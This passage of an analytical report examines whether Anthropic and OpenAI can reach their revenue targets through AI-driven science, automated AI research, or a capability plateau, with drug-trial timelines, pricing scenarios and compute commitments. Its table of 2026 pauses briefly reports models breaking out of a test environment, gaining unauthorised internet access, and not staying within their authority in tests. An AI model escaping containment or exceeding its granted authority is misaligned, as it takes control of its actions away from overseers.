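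OpenAI soon played this down. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that OpenAI researcher Kevin Weil said the company wasn't doing such deals, and that any future one would be a separate agreement with a company, not a claim on users' discoveries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company wasn't doing this now but might one day invest in expensive scientific projects.

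By August, OpenAI was letting some large customers pay only when its AI completed a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. But these were tasks like customer support requests. In *AI Is changing the price of work*, Hoffman (2026) expects AI companies to want a direct share of the new business they make possible, so the idea of taking a share may return.

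Neither company has said how much of its revenue target should come from discoveries, but a large share would require very high sales. For example, if Anthropic earned a 5% royalty on medicines, those medicines would need annual sales of $400 billion to bring in $20 billion a year, a tenth of its 2028 target.

That is a fifth of the $2 trillion life-sciences market that Anthropic cites in its share prospectus. Cabot Wealth describes the $2 trillion as spending by drug companies, but it is probably closer to what the world pays for medicines. The industry would buy research tools from the smaller budget it spends on bringing new treatments to market, which is hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to MedCity News.

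Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, said that how to make money from life sciences is "a question Anthropic hasn't figured out yet", according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. But he thinks a drugmaker such as Eli Lilly would pay hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to make its arthritis drug 2% better. At $1 billion each, Anthropic would need to sell 20 such improvements a year to earn the same $20 billion.

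### What AI discovered in 2026

The most striking results are in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. One contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

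OpenAI chose what to publish, so the 722 manuscripts don't show how often the model fails. FrontierMath Erdős is a better guide to the failure rate because it set its problems in advance and limited what a model could spend on them. It has 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI solved two of them (3%) within the budget.

An AI system that succeeds 3% of the time can still be worth paying for when a computer can check its answers, because a failed attempt uses only computing time. But few companies buy proofs, and OpenAI gave its manuscripts away. In biology, where customers would pay far more, checking an answer takes laboratory work and often years of trials.

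A dispute over credit has also arisen in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions). A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A lab that wanted a royalty would have to settle this kind of dispute with its customer, who would have an incentive to say that its own scientists did the important part.

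### One drug, from candidate to sale

Anthropic has begun working on its own drugs. It bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in shares and has built a laboratory for physical experiments near San Francisco, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. In October it bought Mithril Medicine, a one-employee company developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026).

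A new drug has to pass several stages before anyone can sell it. Once researchers have chosen a candidate, they test it in animals and work out how to make it. Phase 1 trials then test its safety in a small number of people, phase 2 trials check for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials compare it with existing treatments or a placebo in a large group. Finally, a regulator reviews the results.

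The table follows a drug candidate that researchers choose in January 2027. It allows one year for the animal tests, which is quick. The other durations and the success rates are 2011 to 2020 averages from BIO, the American biotechnology trade group.

| Stage | Typical duration | Chance of passing | Share of candidates in trials still left | Stage ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests and manufacturing | 1 year | Not counted | 100% | Start of 2028 |
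| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 52% | Spring 2030 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | 15% | Late 2033 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | 9% | Early 2037 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | 8% | Mid-2038 |

At the end of 2030 this drug would be in phase 2 and not yet on sale. A lab with a share in 100 such candidates could expect about eight to reach the market, starting in 2038. If AI halved the length of every stage, the first sale would come in autumn 2032. To sell the drug by the end of 2030, developers would have to complete every stage almost three times as fast as usual.

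AI can help least with clinical trials, the slowest part of drug development. In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) points out that AI-designed candidates do better than others in phase 1 but are no more likely to win approval. He argues that trials, not ideas for drugs, hold medicine back, and that using AI to run trials would bring only modest savings. His comparison of approval rates must rest on few drugs, since a candidate chosen as recently as 2020 would normally still be in trials. But even if AI-designed drugs prove more likely to succeed, their trials will still take years.

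Rare diseases are the most likely exception. BIO found that 17% of drug candidates for rare diseases win approval, about twice the overall rate, and regulators sometimes approve such drugs before phase 3. A drug that entered human trials in January 2027 and skipped phase 3 could go on sale in early 2034. But rare diseases have few patients, and Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said in June that the company would work in areas that drug companies don't find financially attractive. Drugs for rare diseases are therefore an unlikely source of revenue for any target.

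Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is much more optimistic about medicine. In August he wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in roughly five to ten years. Even on that schedule, the cures would arrive between 2031 and 2036, after the last of the published revenue targets.

### Research income that could arrive sooner

AI labs can sell tools to researchers long before the research produces anything. Anthropic's Claude Science brings together the databases, lab software and computing power that researchers otherwise have to use separately. When a researcher asks it to screen for a promising compound, it runs the analysis and returns the results. A drugmaker pays for this whether or not the compound becomes a medicine.

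The dates below are judgments based on how long it takes to check each kind of result.

| Source of income | What the customer pays for | When it could begin |
|---|---|---|
| Software for researchers | Faster analysis and planning of experiments | Already under way |
| Chip design | Engineering work | Now, on the same terms as coding |
| Milestone payments | A drug candidate that reaches an agreed stage, such as the first human trial | From about 2028 |
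| New materials | A recipe that a factory can use | Around 2030 |
| Drug royalties | A share of sales | The 2030s |

Chip design is the closest of these to programming. Engineers write much of a chip's design in code and test it in simulation before a factory makes anything, so an agent can check a good part of its own work. A new battery material, like a chip, needs no clinical trial, but someone has to make it, test how it ages and build a production line.

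Software for researchers is probably the largest of the sources that could bring in revenue by 2028. If the drug industry spent $300 billion a year on development and put 5% of it into AI, all the labs together would earn $15 billion a year. Milestone payments would be smaller. If drugmakers started trials of 100 AI-designed candidates a year and paid a lab $20 million for each, the lab would earn $2 billion a year, or 1% of Anthropic's 2028 target.

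These sums would help, but they are small next to those from coding and office work. Even the full $15 billion would be about 2% of Goldman Sachs's forecast for Anthropic in 2030.

### How faster AI research would raise revenue

Faster AI research earns a lab more only if its next models are better or arrive sooner.

Under the AI Futures Project's formula, the labs don't need faster progress to meet their revenue targets, because less than a year of progress at the recent rate would bring Anthropic's revenue to $200 billion a year.

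Data on real work suggest that the targets do depend on AI doing new research. If the length of tasks they can complete doubles every four months, OpenAI's own agents will not reach week-long jobs at 80% success until early 2029, too late for Anthropic's 2028 target. If AI cut the doubling time to two months, they would reach that level around the end of 2027.

Competition gives each lab a further reason to automate research. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of Claude sales, before research and other costs, according to the journalist Casey Newton in an NPR interview (Inskeep and Newton, 2026, *Anthropic is preparing to go public. A look at the company's plan*). He thinks it can charge so much because it has arguably had the best model for most of the past year or two. If every lab sped up its research equally, competition would keep prices down, but a lab that fell behind would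 lose customers and have to cut its prices further.

### How much of the research AI already does

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude's share of the company's code is much higher and reached 90% in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

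By the bottleneck formula, Anthropic would progress 1.35 times as fast if Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. Claude also helps people with the work it doesn't lead, so the true effect could be larger.

Anthropic analyzed its pace and found no sustained doubling. METR's October estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the speed-up may be recent. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic wrote in its amended November prospectus that its internal assessments suggest a sharp acceleration could come very soon, though it hasn't classified any existing model as capable of causing one.

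OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its post *Research acceleration* (2026). In September it said it had already built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. If the company meets the 2028 date, the automated researcher could improve the models OpenAI sells in 2029 and 2030, when it needs most of its revenue growth in dollars.

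Choosing the right experiment and judging its result are harder to automate than running it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

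Two papers are a small sample, and both labs have since released better models. But the result fits METR's finding that models are still poor at designing new tests for AI systems. AI may therefore greatly speed up experiments while people still decide which ones to run, which would limit how much faster a lab can improve its models.

### Is self-improvement the core of Anthropic's plan?

Fortune (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors. Jasmine Sun, writing in the New York Times, comes close to thezvi's view that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan. She expects Anthropic to spend the money from its share sale on "more compute to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do" (quoted in The Week).

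Anthropic could meet its 2028 revenue target without a model that builds its own successor, provided that ordinary progress continues. In its prospectus, it identifies ordinary knowledge work as its near-term opportunity. It also describes a future "Powerful AI" that would outperform top human experts in nearly every intellectual field, run for weeks with little human help and operate laboratory equipment, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*.

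Anthropic also treats self-improvement as a danger to the business. Models could pass flaws on to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also warns that models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. This has begun to happen on a small scale. Anthropic acknowledges that it has sometimes recognized jumps in its models' abilities only after it had finished developing them.

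The company promises to keep people involved in AI development even if full automation becomes technically possible. If it keeps that promise, its research will go more slowly than its models would allow, and a rival that made no such promise could overtake it.

Full self-improvement would probably come too late for the 2028 target. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even if this happens, the successor might not go on sale until 2029. It could still affect OpenAI's 2030 target and analysts' 2030 forecasts for Anthropic.

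## What happens to revenue if AI capability stops improving after 2026?

If the best AI models stopped improving at the end of 2026, the labs' revenue could keep growing for years, because most companies have barely begun to use existing models. But the labs would probably miss their targets. Under mid-range assumptions, Anthropic would reach between half and four-fifths of its 2028 target, and OpenAI about a third of its 2030 target.

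The main problem would be falling prices. Customers now pay the labs mostly for their newest models, and without new ones, cheaper rivals could catch up within months. Anthropic has about $452 billion in bills for computing power and equipment due by the end of 2030, much of which it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity.

### What could cause a plateau?

A plateau is a period in which the best available models stop getting meaningfully more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 14 points a year since 2024, so a gain of less than three points in a year would be a reasonable sign of a plateau. Technical limits, a shortage of computing power or money, or a deliberate pause could each cause a plateau.

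The case for technical limits is that current training methods will soon become too expensive to scale up. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of posts on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that labs got much of their recent progress from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on each answer. Labs could multiply their spending on both quickly when it was small, but it is now large.

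Progress showed no sign of slowing in 2026. The Epoch index was still rising at its usual pace in September, and in its October review of Anthropic, METR found that models were improving about twice as fast as before. Labs can also offset the high cost of computing with better algorithms, which AI now helps them find. But Ord's slowdown starts in 2027, so the 2026 data can't rule it out.

A shortage of computing power could slow progress even if the methods still worked, because labs use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand for Claude in the third quarter exceeded what it had booked, so it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

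AI labs could run short of money if investors lost patience. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (econjared, 2026) calculates that Anthropic must earn $519 billion a year by 2031 to justify a $2 trillion valuation, and that half as much revenue would halve the valuation. Anthropic's offer price in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has yet to issue, according to The Tech Portal, so it needs less revenue than a $2 trillion valuation would require. But econjared expects any fall in Anthropic's valuation to spread to other AI companies, which would find it harder to pay for larger models. Disappointing revenue could therefore cause a plateau in AI capability as well as result from one.

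### The pauses of 2026

Labs can also slow down on purpose, and in 2026 they did so several times.

| Date in 2026 | What the lab held back | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's Mythos model | About four months |
| August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, after its models broke out of a test environment | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models, after one of them got limited internet access | 11 days |
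| October | Public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests | Shelved, but GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November |
| November | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January |

Heath (2026) reported the August pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and The Tribune reported the September pause in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported the shelved release.

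Between those events, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but that progress would "still seem fast". The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

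Amodei announced Anthropic's own delay in a second essay on 30 November. It affects pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge dataset. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

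Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

These delays are much too short to count as a plateau. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points on the Epoch index. Under the AI Futures Project's formula, a six-week delay would leave Anthropic's revenue about 22% lower than it would otherwise have been, until the company caught up. If revenue grows tenfold for every 47 points, as Anthropic's own target implies, it would be about 8% lower. A longer delay could show up in the second half of 2027, according to a Yahoo Finance article that UA.News cites. That is just before the year of Anthropic's target.

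It is also hard to tell how much a lab has slowed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, and it released new models in September and November. The article still argues that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

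A law could force a much longer stop. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, but he considers pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, and think safety requires many years of slower progress. If governments adopted that plan, customers would be using roughly the same models in 2030 as in 2026.

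### Customers, use and price

The effect of a plateau on revenue is easier to see if revenue is split into three parts:

revenue = number of customers × work each customer buys × price of that work

OpenAI would have to multiply its run rate by about 1.6 each year to go from $50 billion at the end of 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Anthropic would have to multiply its revenue by about 1.7 each year to reach its 2028 target from an annualized $68 billion in the third quarter.

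New customers can't account for most of that growth. If firms keep adopting AI at the recent rate, the number using it will grow by about 24% a year. OpenAI would then need each customer to spend about 30% more every year, even as the price of the same work fell.

The research group MIT FutureTech estimated in November 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling five- to tenfold a year. Prices fall because smaller models become able to do what only large ones could do before, chips and software get more efficient, and sellers compete. The price of the tokens for the Bun rewrite, for example, fell from about $165,000 to $13,000 within months.

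For revenue to grow 1.6 times a year while the price falls fivefold, customers have to buy eight times as much work every year:

| Yearly fall in price | Growth in work sold needed each year | Work sold in 2030 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.2 times | About 105 times |
| Fivefold | 8 times | About 4,100 times |
| Tenfold | 16 times | About 66,000 times |

Falling prices have done the labs little harm so far because customers keep moving to newer models. Models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the price of last year's performance could collapse without affecting most of its sales. During a plateau, customers would have no better model to move to, and the price of the best performance would start to fall as the price of older performance always has.

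### How rivals would catch up

The strongest pressure on prices would come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed models. If closed models stopped improving in December 2026 and open models didn't, open models would catch up around April 2027. Any company with enough chips could then sell work of the same quality.

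Anthropic spends about 15 cents of each dollar of Claude sales on serving customers, which leaves about 85 cents before research and other costs. A hosting company with the same serving costs and an equally good open model could charge 30 cents for the same work, twice what it spends. If Anthropic had to match that price, it would need to sell 3.3 times as much work to earn the same revenue.

How far rivals catch up depends on what caused the plateau. If everyone ran into the same technical limit, open-weight developers would catch up with the leading labs but not pass them. If chips were scarce, companies with fewer of them might never catch up. If only American labs paused, foreign developers could overtake them, which would take customers from them as well as lower prices.

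The four-month gap is also an average over benchmarks. An open model could match Claude's test scores and still do worse on day-long jobs, and a bank might pay extra for a supplier that signs a contract and takes responsibility for security. The labs could therefore still charge more than suppliers of open models, but probably not enough to keep prices near their present level.

### Why revenue could still grow

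Only about 23% of American firms use AI, and many of those have just started. Today's models could do some office jobs once someone cleans the data or changes the approval rules.

The software around a model can improve even if the model doesn't, as BBVA's redesigned credit-risk tool and the better-equipped agents on the Remote Labor Index showed. Better software could make an agent reliable enough to do more kinds of work, even if the model's capability stays the same.

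A plateau would even remove one obstacle to adoption, because a bank could approve a model once, build its procedures around it and use it for years.

Costs would probably keep falling as well. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. Without a new generation of models to train, a lab could also cut its research spending. The journalist Reed Albergotti similarly argues that slower development makes it easier for investors to see how the labs will become profitable, according to UA.News. But lower costs help the labs' profits more than their revenue, and if rivals' costs fall too, much of the saving will go to customers.

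### What the third quarter suggests

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a lab's models stop pulling ahead. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from over 140% to 47%. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the company added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. In the quarters covered by its prospectus, the amount added had never fallen before.

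thezvi mainly blames unpopular Claude models, concerns about how Fable retained data, and strong competition from OpenAI. But the shortage of computing power suggests another explanation, since a company can't sell more than it has the capacity to serve. The public figures don't show how much each contributed.

If thezvi is right, the quarter is weaker evidence about a general plateau than it seems, because customers left for a better model. If every lab stopped improving at once, customers would have no better model to switch to, and the labs would lose revenue mainly through price cuts. OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November has the same weakness as evidence, because rivals were selling strong models when GPT-6.2 disappointed.

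A better reason for doubt is how customers respond to lower prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that if the price halved, a firm would use only about 19% more AI output per hour of human work, and its spending would fall by about 40%. That estimate describes programming teams that still need people for review and planning. Demand for new uses, such as fully automated bug fixing, could respond much more strongly, as the doubling of agent use on GitHub in one quarter suggests.

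Cape Fear Advisors, a research newsletter, shows how much the next year depends on which of these patterns continues. It starts from annualized revenue of $67.8 billion and gives two paths for the following year:

- About $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues. The figure matches the result if each quarter's growth rate falls to a little under a third of the previous quarter's, as it did from the second quarter to the third. Growth would almost stop by autumn 2027.
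- About $193 billion at the slowest of the eight growth rates that the newsletter measured from the prospectus. Anthropic would then meet its 2028 target about a year early.

These scenarios come from one commentator, who admits that six quarters of history can't show which is more likely. Analysts expect something in between, with 2027 forecasts averaging $126.9 billion and ranging from $105.0 billion to $153.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The low path implies annualized revenue of only about $77 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, so it would already be too low if Anthropic reached the $100 billion run rate that Reuters' sources predicted for December.

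### Three scenarios to 2030

The three scenarios below assume that AI capability doesn't improve from the end of 2026 until at least 2031. In each, the number of customers grows 24% a year, the rate at which firms have been adopting AI. Anthropic starts with $68 billion in revenue and OpenAI with $50 billion. The scenarios differ in how quickly prices fall and how much more work each customer buys.

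| Scenario | Work per customer, each year | Price of the same work, each year | Revenue growth, each year | Anthropic, end of 2028 | Anthropic, end of 2030 | OpenAI, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price war | 2.5 times | Falls by two-thirds | 3% | $73 billion | $78 billion | $57 billion |
| Steady spending | 2 times | Falls by half | 24% | $105 billion | $161 billion | $118 billion |
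| Deep use | 2 times | Falls by a third | 65% | $186 billion | $508 billion | $374 billion |
| Target | | | | $190–200 billion | None published; analysts forecast $505–685 billion | $350 billion |

The results are year-end run rates, which slightly overstate the labs' revenue for the full year, because a growing company earns less in the earlier months.

In the price war, open-weight models catch up during 2027, and customers buy much more work for almost the same money. Under steady spending, each customer's bill stays the same, so revenue grows only as fast as the number of customers. Both labs fall far short of their targets.

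OpenAI reaches its 2030 target only with deep use, and even then Anthropic narrowly misses its 2028 target. Each customer's bill would have to rise by a third every year even though the AI's work gets no better, which could happen if companies reorganized around agents on a large scale. Prices would also have to fall by only a third a year, much less than a fivefold (80%) fall. OpenAI's revenue run rate at the end of 2027 would still be about $83 billion, less than the $105 billion it reportedly expects to earn in that whole year.

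Even the price war scenario assumes that prices fall more slowly than MIT FutureTech estimated. If prices fell fivefold each year and use grew as it does in that scenario, revenue would shrink by 38% a year. The scenarios use slower falls because prices can't stay below the cost of computing for long, and because a plateau would probably slow some of the research that makes models cheaper to run. Steady spending seems the most likely of the three scenarios.

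Anthropic's projected revenue depends heavily on the starting point. If its run rate reaches $100 billion at the end of December, it would grow to about $154 billion by the end of 2028 with steady spending, roughly four-fifths of the target, or to $273 billion with deep use.

Steady spending would still be an impressive result for an ordinary company. Anthropic's revenue would reach $200 billion around 2031, and the valuation expert Aswath Damodaran's worst case has it at that level in 2036, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Values Anthropic At Under $1.5 Trillion*. But Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power for a much larger business.

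### The bills that don't shrink

Anthropic's prospectus of 2 November listed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and data centers. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, because that deal has no fixed dollar commitment.

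Adding up each scenario's revenue from October 2026 to December 2030 shows whether Anthropic could pay:

| Scenario | Anthropic's revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | Commitments due in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Price war | About $310 billion | $452 billion |
| Steady spending | About $450 billion | $452 billion |
| Deep use | About $910 billion | $452 billion |

Under steady spending, these bills would use up all of Anthropic's revenue, leaving nothing for salaries or the fees that cloud partners keep. In the price war, the company would be more than $140 billion short before paying for anything else. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and the share sale in November added tens of billions. Anthropic could therefore survive a few bad years, but it would spend its reserves on capacity it had ordered for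 growth.

About $213.8 billion of the early-November total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic can leave its agreement of up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI unit on 90 days' notice from March 2027.

The agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much stricter. Anthropic must pay them at least $276.2 billion for capacity whether or not it uses it, but only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If a supplier fell behind schedule, Anthropic would have more time to pay. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven large infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing and found that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70% of that amount.

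Weak revenue would also make one of Anthropic's financing deals more expensive. Anthropic can pay for some of its leased equipment by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to the chipmaker Broadcom at 9% interest. If its revenue misses agreed levels, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

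Computing would also be expensive if revenue did grow. New Street Research forecasts $505 billion in revenue for Anthropic in 2030, close to the result of deep use. It expects the company's computing to cost nearly $314 billion that year, according to CNA. That would be 62 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's plans depend even more on growth. Its July presentation projected $840 billion of revenue and about $280 billion of cash burn from 2026 to 2030, which implies spending of roughly $1.1 trillion, presumably most of it on computing power. If customers' spending held steady, OpenAI would earn only about $350 billion in revenue over those five years. To keep to its spending plan, it would have to raise about $770 billion from investors and lenders, almost three times the cash burn it projected.

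OpenAI could cut that spending, but it is private, so outsiders can't see how much it has already promised to suppliers. It would also have to decide whether to cut before it knew if the plateau was temporary. A lab that cancelled its orders in 2027 and then saw progress resume would have too few chips to train the next model or serve its customers.
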